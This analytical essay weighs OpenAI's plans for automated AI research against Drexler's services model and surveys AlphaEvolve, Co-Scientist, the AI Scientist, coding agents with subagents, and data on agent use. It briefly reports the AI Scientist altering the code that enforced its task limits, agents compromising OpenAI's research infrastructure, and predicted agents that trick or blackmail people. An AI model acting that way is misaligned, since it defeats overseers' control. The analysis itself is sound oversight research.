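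OpenAI's 2028 researcher is harder to classify. People set its overall aim, and a project has an end, at least in principle. But OpenAI has not said whether the system will have a computing budget that it can't raise. On Pachocki's scale, autonomy grows as instructions get vaguer, and the most autonomous system would simply be told to solve alignment. A person would give that instruction, but it has no obvious finishing point, and the system would have to invent most of the intermediate goals. OpenAI does not say that it will have such a system by 2028, but it clearly regards one as desirable if it can be made safe.

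Developers want systems that have broad ability and can work independently for long periods. At the same conference where it celebrated the intern, OpenAI launched what Constantin called "always-on" agents, which have their own cloud computers. None of this requires self-direction. Drexler doubted there would be demand for a single, broadly capable system with its own aims. So far he is right about the demand for systems with their own aims. But he also expected a single, broadly capable system to be unattractive, or at least unnecessary, and developers evidently find that very attractive.

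In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki predicts that "some agents will be pursuing their own objectives" and will bargain with people, trick them or blackmail them. He lists this among the dangers that OpenAI's systems should defend against. Drexler likewise thought that somebody would build a dangerous agent unless others prevented it, and neither man considers such agents a sensible product.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Drexler disagree about what a safe system needs. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether an AI tries to do what it was told, from value alignment, which is whether it acts reasonably when its instructions are unclear, conflicting or absent. He thinks value alignment matters more in the long run, and wants AI to act with "honesty and integrity, and love for humanity" whether or not it believes anyone is watching. Drexler's services were meant to be safe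 because their tasks were limited, so a translation service, for example, would not need to love humanity. If Pachocki thinks his systems will need to, he must expect to give them tasks so broad, in settings so unfamiliar, that the limits of the task no longer keep them safe. Anyone who favours the services account should find this more troubling than developers' use of the word "autonomous", which is common in product launches.

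### Who keeps direction

Much of the confusion about these plans comes from the job titles. A human researcher chooses questions, argues for resources, refuses dull projects and may leave for a competitor. OpenAI's definitions cover only whether a system can finish a piece of research work of a certain size. Pachocki told viewers of the October livestream that the result was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI". Companies hire human interns partly to see whether they will grow into colleagues with ideas of their own, and OpenAI's definition of an intern doesn't include that potential.

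Journalists have sometimes credited the planned systems with powers that the developers did not mention. Kahn described the 2028 system as one that "could set its own research questions" and run experiments with less supervision. That description is not in OpenAI's September post, in which people "set our research priorities", choose between ideas and results, and make the final decisions on scaling, pausing or releasing a system. Kahn's description may well prove accurate, and it fits the 2025 description of a system that forms hypotheses. Drexler's prediction also allows for it, since the prediction reserves only the laboratory's aims for people.

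By that standard every statement from OpenAI supports Drexler. Altman and Pachocki wrote in June that a key long-term role for people would be "deciding what is worth doing", which could have come from Drexler's report. Pachocki gives two different reasons for keeping people in charge. He told MIT Technology Review that he would not yet let AI "take the reins and design the whole thing", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, because the models are not good enough. A better model would remove that reason. His other reason, that of course one wants people to set the goals, does not depend on what models can do, and only that kind of reason will keep people in charge in 2028.

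Drexler thought people would keep directing AI systems because they would give up almost nothing by doing so. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects this to be harder. He calls keeping people involved as the systems improve the "core challenge" of automated research, and he lists working out how to do it among OpenAI's three main priorities. That research would be unnecessary if people kept direction naturally. OpenAI's stated intention is therefore consistent with Drexler's prediction, but Pachocki's view of the difficulty counts against Drexler's reasoning for it.

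The Decoder reports Pachocki's view that data centres could eventually do the work of whole corporations such as OpenAI or Google under the direction of a handful of people, and that this would be "extremely concentrated power". Drexler's prediction would come true in that world, since people would still direct the work, though very few people would do so.

### Investors, recruits and the value of a promise

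OpenAI announced its 2025 deadlines in a livestream on the day it completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise money. In the same livestream, Altman described commitments of about $1.4 trillion for computing infrastructure. OpenAI published its June 2026 plan on the day it confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, as the Chinese outlet 新智元 pointed out in *奥特曼押注2028* (2026). The 2023 announcement of the alignment team ended with an invitation to apply for jobs. Researchers tend to believe that the first laboratory to achieve recursive self-improvement will be very hard to catch, as The Information has reported, so a company that seems likely to be first can hire them more easily.

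Of these audiences, investors and recruits want to hear that the system will be powerful and will arrive soon, while regulators and the public want to hear that people will stay in charge. A sentence such as "people set the goals" pleases the second group without putting off the first, so a company would probably write it whatever it intended. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of companies that mean to keep people in charge would say so, and that 80% of companies that don't would say so too. A company that means it would then be only about 1.2 times as likely to say it (0.95 / 0.80), which makes the sentence hardly better evidence than the guesses about deep learning that failed to separate the two camps in 2019.

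Statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. OpenAI had no obvious commercial reason to write that it does not know how to reach aligned RSI safely, or to let its chief scientist write that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The incentives behind Anthropic's November statement are mixed. Legal liability for misleading statements in a securities filing should discourage companies from inventing claims, but it also encourages them to disclose any risk that might conceivably matter. A threshold met on expectation also makes a company look good when its shares are about to go on sale.

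The 2023 promise of 20% of computing power remains the best guide to how far a stated intention can be trusted. The promise was public and specific, and the people who made it seem to have meant it, but Fortune found that the team never got the computing power. "People still set our research priorities" is a much less definite claim. It would be true whether a scientist spent a week choosing between two lines of work or approved forty experiments in a morning because the agents recommended them.

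## How the automated research systems are designed

Outsiders can't easily check whether people really set a laboratory's priorities, but several developers have published descriptions of working systems that identify the parts, the order in which they run and the point where a person supplies the goal. The developers also chose which results to report, so the descriptions are better evidence of how the systems work than of how well they work.

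Four designs cover most of the range of automated research systems. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for better programs, and Google's Co-Scientist passes hypotheses between agents with fixed roles. The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, runs a project from idea to written paper. The coding agents inside OpenAI and Anthropic work on whatever task a researcher gives them. The designs differ mainly in how much of the research process programmers specified in advance, from nearly all of it in AlphaEvolve to very little in the coding agents.

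### AlphaEvolve

In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe a system of the same name that improves computer programs by trial and error. A person defines the goal, and the system works out how to achieve it. The person supplies a starting program, which can be crude as long as it runs, and marks the blocks of code that the system may change. The person also writes an evaluation function, which takes a candidate program and returns one or more scores. If the goal is to find a large graph with some property, the function runs the candidate, checks that the resulting graph has the property, and returns the graph's size. For a machine-learning problem, the function may train a whole model and measure its accuracy.

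Ordinary software then repeats the same steps, often thousands of times:

1. It draws a program from a database of earlier attempts, plus a few others to serve as inspiration.
2. It puts those programs and their scores into a prompt, with instructions for proposing changes.
3. A language model writes an edit, which consists of a passage to find in the code and new code to put in its place.
4. The software applies the edit and runs the evaluation function on the new program.
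5. It stores the new program and its scores in the database, where later rounds can draw on them.

Selection happens in the first step, since the database tends to return programs that scored well. It also keeps a variety of other programs so that the search does more than refine the best one so far. Gemini 2.0 Flash writes many edits quickly, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributes a better one. Candidates first go through tests that need little computing, and only the promising ones go on to harder tests. A full evaluation can take around 100 hours of computing.

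AlphaEvolve's models never choose the problem, the scoring method or the order of the steps, so it is a fixed workflow, although Google DeepMind calls it an agent. It is the closest of the four designs to Drexler's bounded service.

Google applied AlphaEvolve to the infrastructure that trains and runs its own models. One task was to write a rule for assigning computing jobs to machines in its data centres, where a machine can run out of memory while its processors sit idle. AlphaEvolve found a rule a few lines long. Engineers tested it in a simulator and on recent workloads that the search had not used, then introduced it in all the data centres. It recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. The rule only ranks machines after other software has excluded those that can't run the job, so a bad rule could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine without room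 for it. Google chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning for this task partly because engineers can read and debug a short rule.

Another task was to speed up a kernel, a small program that does one heavy calculation on an AI chip, in this case a large matrix multiplication. Engineers have to decide how to cut the multiplication into pieces that suit the chip. AlphaEvolve's method of choosing the pieces made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' method did, and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. Those figures suggest that the kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of training time. The search took days, while engineers had previously needed months. Novikov and colleagues also report a simplified circuit for Google's AI chips, though a standard design tool independently found the same saving.

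By 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its next chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). It was also selling the system to Google Cloud customers. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview, and general release followed in July 2026. One customer, the payments company Klarna, used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

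According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, Google provides the models, the program database and the software that builds the prompts, while customers must build the evaluator. Building the evaluator is often the hard part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints on their problems and what they needed to reward. In terms of Drexler's score, *V* − *aR* − *bU*, the user writes *V* and can add a penalty for computing time, but an unwanted effect counts against a program only if somebody thought to measure it.

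### Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist proposes research hypotheses, mostly in biomedicine. It was not designed for AI research, but it clearly divides research among named roles, as Drexler's account would lead us to expect. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes six specialised agents and a Supervisor agent that allocates work and computing time among them.

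A scientist writes a research goal, with any constraints, and the system turns it into criteria for judging hypotheses. The Generation agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate between experts. The Reflection agent reviews each draft like a journal referee. It first discards obviously flawed ideas, then searches for earlier work, and may break a hypothesis into its assumptions and check them one at a time. The Proximity agent groups similar hypotheses and helps remove duplicates.

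The Ranking agent then runs a tournament scored with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Each new hypothesis starts at 1,200 points. The agent compares two hypotheses at a time, and the winner gains points while the loser drops. Under the standard chess formula, a hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76% of the time. An unexpected win changes the ratings more than an expected one. The agent compares leading hypotheses through debates of several turns and weaker ones through a single quick comparison. The Evolution agent then combines, simplifies or extends the leaders. Its versions enter the tournament as new hypotheses and don't replace the originals, so a bad revision doesn't erase a good idea.

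Finally, the Meta-review agent summarises recurring criticisms. For example, if most reviews of proposed brain drugs address whether the drug can pass from the blood into the brain, the summary helps to ensure that every later review does too. The software adds this summary to the other agents' prompts in the next round. Gottweis and colleagues write that such feedback enables "recursive self-improvement", but it improves only the hypotheses and the written advice, without changing any model's parameters.

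Across 203 research goals, the hypotheses' ratings rose the longer the system ran. This is weak evidence of quality because Gemini both wrote the hypotheses and judged the matches between them. Laboratory tests of seven of the system's drug combinations on two lines of leukaemia cells are more convincing. Two combinations had a clear synergistic effect in both lines, four in only one, and one in neither. A clinician had spent less than an hour writing the goal and about three hours choosing which candidates to test. Scientists can also change the goal during a run or enter their own hypotheses in the tournament, so people decide the purpose of the research and have the final say over the result.

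### The AI Scientist

AlphaEvolve and Co-Scientist each do only part of a research project. The AI Scientist was an early attempt to automate a whole project in machine learning, where every experiment can run on a computer. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version. A person supplies a small working experiment, such as code that trains a little language model on Shakespeare. A language model suggests ideas for extending it and scores each one for interest, novelty and feasibility. The system then searches a database of papers and throws out ideas that too closely resemble published work.

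A coding assistant called Aider then plans the experiments and edits the code. If a run fails, the software returns the error message to Aider, which can try to fix the code up to four times. The model runs up to five experiments, taking notes and revising its plan after each one. It then fills in a conference paper template section by section, searches for references in up to 20 rounds, and corrects any errors that stop the document from compiling. Another model reviews the paper. Each paper cost less than $15 to produce.

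The system could make any change to the experiment's code, which Lu and colleagues admitted "occasionally leads to unexpected outcomes". It could change the program that enforced some of the task's limits.

A second version, released in April 2025, no longer needed the starting code, as Scripps AI Enablement's *AI Scientist (Sakana)* records. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. A progress manager takes each project through four stages, each with a stopping rule: a basic working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and tests that remove one component at a time to see what it contributed. Within a stage, the system explores a branching tree of experiments, each limited to an hour, and runs several branches at once. It sometimes repairs a broken branch and otherwise extends a promising one. At the end of the stage, a model picks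 the best result as the starting point for the next.

The person running this version chooses only a subfield or broad theme, and the system finds its own question. Of the four designs, this one most explicitly leaves the choice of research question to the system, but its ambition comes from a prompt. In the version with starting code, the prompt tells the model to act as an "ambitious AI PhD student" who wants to publish a significant paper. The project ends when the system has a finished document. The 2024 paper notes that the process could in principle repeat without end, with each paper and its review informing the next idea. A programmer could therefore turn a bounded service into something much closer to an open-ended one by leaving the loop running, without changing the model.

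An automated reviewer judges the papers by combining five reviews into a verdict, using a leading conference's guidelines. On papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training, its balanced accuracy was 66%, the same as human reviewers achieved in an earlier experiment at another conference. But it accepted 52% of the papers that should have been rejected, while the human reviewers accepted 17%. The human reviewers were much more likely to reject papers that deserved acceptance. The automated reviewer's leniency makes its verdict a poor target to optimize for when a system can write hundreds of papers.

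The researchers therefore also submitted three papers to human reviewers at a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations, with the organisers' permission. One scored high enough that it would probably have been accepted, but the researchers withdrew it, as they had agreed to do in advance. People had selected the most promising work at each stage but had not edited the papers. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the researchers judged that none of the three papers met the standard of the main conference.

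### Coding agents that start other agents

In AlphaEvolve, Co-Scientist and the AI Scientist, programmers defined a research process and had models carry out its steps. A general coding agent has no built-in research process, so its model chooses each step as it works.

One of the agent's tools can start another agent, called a subagent. The first agent's model writes an assignment in ordinary language, and the harness starts a second loop with that text and its own set of tools. When the subagent finishes, the harness adds its report to the text that the first model reads. The subagent may be another copy of the same model, and it need not have seen the first agent's work. Using subagents allows several parts of a job to run at once and keeps the details of each part from filling up the limited amount of text that a model can take in. Co-Scientist's programmers gave it a reviewer, but this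 agent can create a reviewer for one task and do without one for the next.

OpenAI counts these subagents alongside the agents that its researchers launch themselves, and many researchers run four or more at a time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, also describes agents that can run code and "delegate hours of work to other agents". An agent that delegates work does part of a manager's job, which Drexler allowed for.

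Anthropic used a larger team to study an alignment problem, how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. It gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 their own sandboxes (closed-off workspaces), along with a shared forum for findings and a storage system. Each copy also had access to a server that scored its results and started with a deliberately vague direction, The Decoder reported. The agents then proposed hypotheses, designed experiments and compared findings without further guidance.

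The score was the share of a performance gap that a method recovers. It is calculated as (*P* − *W*) / (*S* − *W*), where *W* is the weak supervisor's performance, *S* is the strong model's performance when it learns from correct answers, and *P* is the strong model's performance when it learns from the weak supervisor. For example, if *W* is 60, *S* is 80 and *P* is 75, the method has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 75% of the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

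People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, much as people give AlphaEvolve its evaluation function. The agents were free to decide everything else. But the winning method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the high score overstated how much of the original problem the agents had solved. Anthropic again supplied the targets in a later project, in which Claude trained models to do better on public benchmarks of faults such as deception and sycophancy.

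### One research task in two designs

Novikov and colleagues illustrate AlphaEvolve with the example of improving an image classifier. An engineer marks the definition of the network and the training settings as open to change, but not the evaluation function. The prompt shows the current program, which classifies 86.2% of the images correctly, and an earlier one that managed 79.6%. The model responds with an edit that adds weight decay, a technique that shrinks the network's parameters slightly at each training step, and increases the number of main blocks in the network from three to six. The software applies the edit, trains the new network, scores it and saves the result.

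If the score goes up, the team has a better classifier, but it doesn't know whether weight decay helped, because the edit changed two things at once. Later rounds might happen to separate them, but the system isn't rewarded for doing so. To find out, the engineer would have to allow changes only to the weight decay setting, and then a simple comparison would be enough. The winning program may also have scored well partly by luck, after thousands of attempts on the same images. Google's engineers dealt with this problem in the kernel project by keeping half of the test cases out of the search.

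A coding agent would get the task as a sentence or two, with access to the training code and perhaps a limit on computing time. It could read the code, add weight decay as an option, and plan a comparison in which nothing else changes. It might start several subagents to repeat the training from different random starting points, and another to look for mistakes in the data-loading code. If a run crashed, the agent could read the error, fix the code and try again. At the end, it would write a report on whether weight decay helped and by how much.

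This looks much more like research, because the agent can investigate the question the team actually asked. The agent also makes more of the decisions that determine the answer, which may include how many runs are enough, which measure of performance to use and which odd results to treat as mistakes. A researcher who reads only the final report has to take those decisions on trust.

| | AlphaEvolve | General coding agent |
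|---|---|---|
| Where the task ends | When the search uses up its budget or the engineer stops it | When the model's output indicates that it has finished, or the harness reaches a limit |
| Who defines success | The engineer, in code outside the blocks open to change | The researcher, often in words; the agent may write the measurement itself |
| What persists | The database of programs and scores, and any program that engineers adopt | Code, logs, notes, trained models and any changes that enter the shared codebase |
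| What the system may alter | The marked blocks | Anything its permissions allow, which may include the tests |

The last row matters most for the services account. AlphaEvolve's limits are part of its design, whereas a coding agent's limits depend on its instructions and the permissions people give it. Those permissions can fail, as they did when agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure. After discovering this, OpenAI shut down the container service it used to run programs in isolated environments during training on July 20, 2026. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions.

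People can still give a general agent a task as narrow as AlphaEvolve's. Anthropic tests each model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. The agent rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. This task is a bounded service because its goal and score are fixed, even though the agent could do many other jobs.

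An experiment's result must also pass through several more stages before it changes a commercial model. At OpenAI, staff need evaluations and infrastructure to test a promising idea at scale. They must catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, then integrate the idea into the main training run. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to the company's codebase before it can take effect. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. These stages are the recognisable divisions of work that Drexler expected to survive automation, even where AI does much of the work within them.

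### Whether the components are specialised

These systems use separately trained specialist models for very few of their roles. Co-Scientist's agents, from the Supervisor to the reviewer, all used Gemini 2.0 models and differed in their instructions. AlphaEvolve's two models differ in speed and strength. Anthropic's nine automated alignment researchers were copies of one model.

The AI Scientist uses the most varied set of models. Its template-free version used OpenAI's o3 for ideas and criticism, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for code, GPT-4o for examining charts and o4-mini for reviewing. Lu and colleagues picked these models for their reasoning or their price, and none of the four was built for its role in the project. The papers also got better ratings from the automated reviewer as the system used newer general models.

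AlphaEvolve's history is also strong evidence against the strict reading of Drexler's prediction, in which different tasks need substantially distinct systems. Its predecessor, FunSearch, used small models trained only on code and gained nothing from larger ones. AlphaEvolve uses large general models, and its results improve as the models do. Google DeepMind had also built a more specialised system for finding faster ways to multiply matrices. Novikov and colleagues report that the general-purpose AlphaEvolve improved the best known methods for 14 sizes of matrix. For two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, it found a method that uses 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years.

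The systems still use specialised tools. Co-Scientist can call on AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, and all four designs depend on ordinary software that does one thing reliably, such as running code or searching for papers. These tools can matter a great deal. When Gottweis and colleagues gave the Reflection agent a set of published ideas, it rated their novelty at 6.14 out of 10 without a search tool and 2.38 with one. Search made it a competent judge of novelty without special training. Most of these tools aren't AI systems, though, and Drexler's prediction was about specialised AI.

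A defender of the services account could still rely on the loose reading, which counts one model playing several roles as several components. Separate roles have some benefit, since a reviewer that starts with a fresh prompt, without the originator's hours of work on the idea, may catch a flaw that the originator missed. But the reviewer learned from the same data and may share the originator's blind spots, which is less likely with separately trained systems. Adding a role to Co-Scientist also takes a new set of instructions, whereas a true specialist might need its own training project. On the loose reading, though, almost any program that prompts a model in two different ways would confirm the prediction.

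The defender has a better argument, which distinguishes tasks from components. AlphaEvolve's task is about as bounded as a research task can be, but the models inside it can also write poetry and plan holidays. Drexler allowed for something like this when he imagined a translation service with superhuman knowledge of chemistry and history. His account of bounded tasks can therefore hold even if his prediction about specialised components was wrong.

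### Whether the builder is separate from the product

Companies now use the models they sell to help build later models. Gemini was a commercial product when AlphaEvolve used it to speed up Gemini's training. In July 2026 The Information reported that Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, would choose GPT-5.6, the company's latest announced model, over a human research intern for most tasks. Claude writes code for customers and for the teams that train later Claude models.

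On one reading, this is what Drexler predicted. A released model's parameters are fixed, and the kernel that AlphaEvolve improved made training Gemini cheaper without changing the copies of Gemini that were doing the search. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that each cycle of the feedback loop takes months. People can still stop a training run or decline to release the result. They can also restrict one version and keep working with others, which would be impossible with Good's self-improving machine because it has no separate versions. In August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that a model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted it to more secure research environments while teams moved much of their work to other models.

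As it runs, AlphaEvolve can have a model suggest new instructions for its own prompts, which it evolves in a separate database just as it evolves programs. This is the closest AlphaEvolve comes to self-modification, but the result is text that an engineer can read or delete. Novikov and colleagues suggest going further by training the next base model to reproduce what the current one achieves with AlphaEvolve's help. That would put the search's gains into the new model's parameters, which are much harder to inspect, though it would still take a separate training run.

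On the other reading, the separation meant that products such as Drexler's online translator would lack the abilities of the systems that made them. But a general model sold today as a translator can also design and run machine-learning experiments. The builder can also be a product, as when Klarna bought access to AlphaEvolve and used it to speed up the training of its own model. Builder and product are now separate mainly in time, because this year's model helps make next year's and each can do both jobs.

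That kind of separation protects against fewer problems. If a translation system can't do AI research, a tester can rule out a whole class of accidents that can't be ruled out in the same way for a general model. Faults can also pass between versions more easily when one model helps write its successor's training code and another copy of that model reviews the changes. Human staff and conventional tests provide some independent checks, but the automated reviewer is not fully independent of the model that wrote the code.

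The decision about release also comes later than in Drexler's picture. Anthropic reports that its staff had access to Mythos Preview before it became available outside the company. By the time a lab decides whether to release a new model, the model may already have spent weeks writing code and running experiments internally. Withholding it from customers would not undo any work it had already contributed to the next version.

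## How research work is divided between people and agents

If a model can spend weeks helping to build its successor before anyone decides on a release, it matters how much of that work the model does. Three leading developers published figures on this in September and October 2026 that appear to conflict. OpenAI reported that agents ran for about three working days for every day a person worked. Anthropic said Claude wrote over 90% of its code but led only about a quarter of its research. Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its code but had not significantly sped up its research.

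All of these can be true together because the companies measured different things: how long agents run, who writes the code, how often people have to help, who leads a project and how fast the models improve. Any one of these measures can change while the others stay the same.

### How much researchers use agents

OpenAI calculated that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, and the figure includes subagents. eWeek worked out that this comes to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human workday, or roughly one agent running day and night for every member of staff. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked.

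Running time is a poor measure of what agents achieve. An agent that spends six hours looking for a bug in the wrong file adds as much to total running time as one that spends six hours fixing it. A faster model that did the same jobs in half the time would lower the total, although the researchers would be better off.

OpenAI also published what its staff's use of agents would cost at the prices it charges customers. The median researcher, ranked by use, made only modest use of agents in January but used more than $600 worth a day by mid-August. The researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth a day. Because use is so uneven, the average of 3.1 probably overstates what agents do for a typical researcher. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or maintain infrastructure. OpenAI repeated the 3.1 figure in *The work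 now within reach* to support its argument that customers will find more and more work worth giving to AI. OpenAI sells AI by usage, so it has an obvious interest in presenting heavy use as progress.

The number of experiments that each active experimenter ran is closer to research output. In August 2026 it reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, even though the company had restricted some training since July. The rise coincided with wider use of Codex, but OpenAI also had far more computing power than in 2025, which allows more experiments whether people or agents set them up.

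### Which parts of research agents do

To find out what the agents were doing, OpenAI used a classification from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Epoch modelled it on O*NET, a long-established system for classifying work of all kinds, and divided AI research and development into six phases:

- **Decide:** what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources
- **Design:** research ideas and engineering specifications
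- **Build:** code and datasets
- **Run:** training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models to users
- **Analyse:** experiments, models, deployment and other people's work
- **Communicate:** findings, feedback, status and decisions

OpenAI then sorted its coding agents' tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, into this scheme's categories. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August the agents were doing more work in every category, with notable growth in technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning remained "a minimal fraction" of their output.

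Changes in OpenAI staff's behavior support part of this picture. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other staffed channel where they asked those questions instead. This is more persuasive than a count of tokens because it shows researchers asking colleagues less often for help they used to need.

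Drexler's prediction of task-by-task automation has held up so far. Agents took over much of the coding and troubleshooting, while people continued to do nearly all the high-level planning. This unevenness is evidence that research still divides into recognisable stages. OpenAI's success in sorting the work into Epoch's categories is weaker evidence, because a classifier with a fixed set of categories assigns everything to one of them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, likewise reports that some components of AI research are becoming automated while people remain involved.

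Drexler's rivals expected much the same result, so it is only weak support for his prediction. His account also fits less well in one respect. He described automation as arriving gradually, through many tools, but at OpenAI the agents' work grew in every category over the same eight months. When a single model does the coding, monitoring and troubleshooting, a better version can advance all three at once. The tasks differ much more in how far automation has gone than in when it began.

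Token counts are also a weak measure of who makes decisions. Writing the code for an experiment may take thousands of tokens, while deciding to abandon it takes about ten. If agents made half of a laboratory's important decisions, planning might still be a very small fraction of their output. Agents also make some planning decisions while writing code.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) avoids this problem by looking at decisions instead of text. The company analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it, which is the division of labour that Drexler expected. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction. The users came from every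 major occupation, so the findings may not describe work inside an AI laboratory.

### How often people step in

OpenAI also measured whether its agents succeeded at what researchers asked. It used an AI classifier to review the agents' sessions and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. From January to July 2026, success rates generally rose across several levels of difficulty. But agents still needed a lot of steering, especially on more complex tasks. Over the latest six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

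Those results cover only tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish, and they exclude cases where the classifier was uncertain. Research tasks often have no clear outcome, so the measured tasks are probably easier to judge than the rest, and perhaps easier to do. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents. If they keep the tasks they expect agents to fail, success rates will be higher than they would be across all research. If they give agents harder tasks as they gain confidence, the rates will understate how much the agents have improved. A count of interventions also counts a reminder about a file name the same as fixing a badly designed experiment.

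The intervention figure is compatible with the statement by OpenAI's Tejal Patwardhan in September that models had completed more than a third of day-long research tasks without help. She was counting all the tasks attempted, while the intervention rate applies only to successes. If agents succeed at 80% of such tasks and people step in on 55% of those successes, for example, the agents finish 0.80 × 0.45, or 36%, of all the tasks unaided.

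At Google DeepMind, about 88% of code changes in October still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). This is hard to compare with OpenAI's rate, which looks much better, because a code change can range from one line to a new training system, and steering it may only mean asking for a different approach. The figure helps explain how AI can write most of a company's code without replacing its programmers. An agent might write every line of a change, but only after an engineer has told it twice that it was solving the wrong problem.

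### Who writes the code and who leads the work

Anthropic has published the highest figures for the share of code written by AI. Earlier in 2026, The Next Web reported a share of 80% in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In August, the company's risk report put Claude's share at a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). By September, Claude was writing over 90% of code contributions, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported on in October. According to the same filing, the daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, and engineers were increasingly directing and reviewing the work instead of writing it line by line.

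A 45-fold increase in code does not imply a 45-fold increase in research, because code is only part of research. Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated the research gain from an earlier, smaller increase: in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 (Kwa 2026). He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before and applied several standard economic models, all of which implied that a researcher's effective output had more than doubled. He presented this as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagreed.

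A simple formula (not Kwa's own) illustrates this kind of calculation. Let research output be √(*C* × *E*), where *C* is the amount of code and *E* is everything else research needs, such as ideas and analysis. If *E* stays the same, an eightfold rise in *C* raises output by √8, or about 2.8 times, and a 45-fold rise raises it about 6.7 times. Nobody has reported an increase in output close to 6.7 times at Anthropic. Some of the extra code is therefore likely to be worth less than the code people used to write, or to be held up by a shortage of something else, such as chips. The jump from eight to 45 in one quarter also suggests that the two figures measure slightly different things.

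Engineers may also now write code that they would once have skipped. In a survey of AI use published in May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed (how much longer a task would have taken without AI) and value (what a person's team or managers would find worthwhile). Speed can exaggerate the benefit because people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that were never a priority. For example, if an agent takes ten minutes to build a dashboard that would have taken an engineer two days, the engineer gains two days only if somebody needed the dashboard.

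Anthropic's estimate of who leads its research is more relevant to Drexler's account. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised all of this work, so "led" does not mean Claude worked alone or chose what the company should study.

The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Models can rate far more work than people could read, and consistent ratings can reveal a trend even if they are too high or too low overall. But deciding who led a piece of research takes more judgement than identifying who wrote a line of code. If a scientist suggests a topic in one sentence and Claude plans and runs the study, fair-minded raters might disagree about who led. The share also depends on how the rater weights different pieces of work.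 Claude could lead a quarter of the work by handling many small investigations while people led every project that changed the next model.

The rise from under 1% to 26% has attracted more attention than either number. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might have nearly automated it by the end of that year. The February and August figures alone are consistent with a wide range of dates. A straight line from 1% through 26% reaches half the work in about February 2027, while an S-shaped curve through the same points, which new technologies often follow, reaches half in October 2026. The rise could also level off early if the remaining work is harder to hand over, as we would expect if automation proceeds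 task by task.

### Whether research is going faster

METR has done the most thorough outside study of speed, with staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people interviewed around fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

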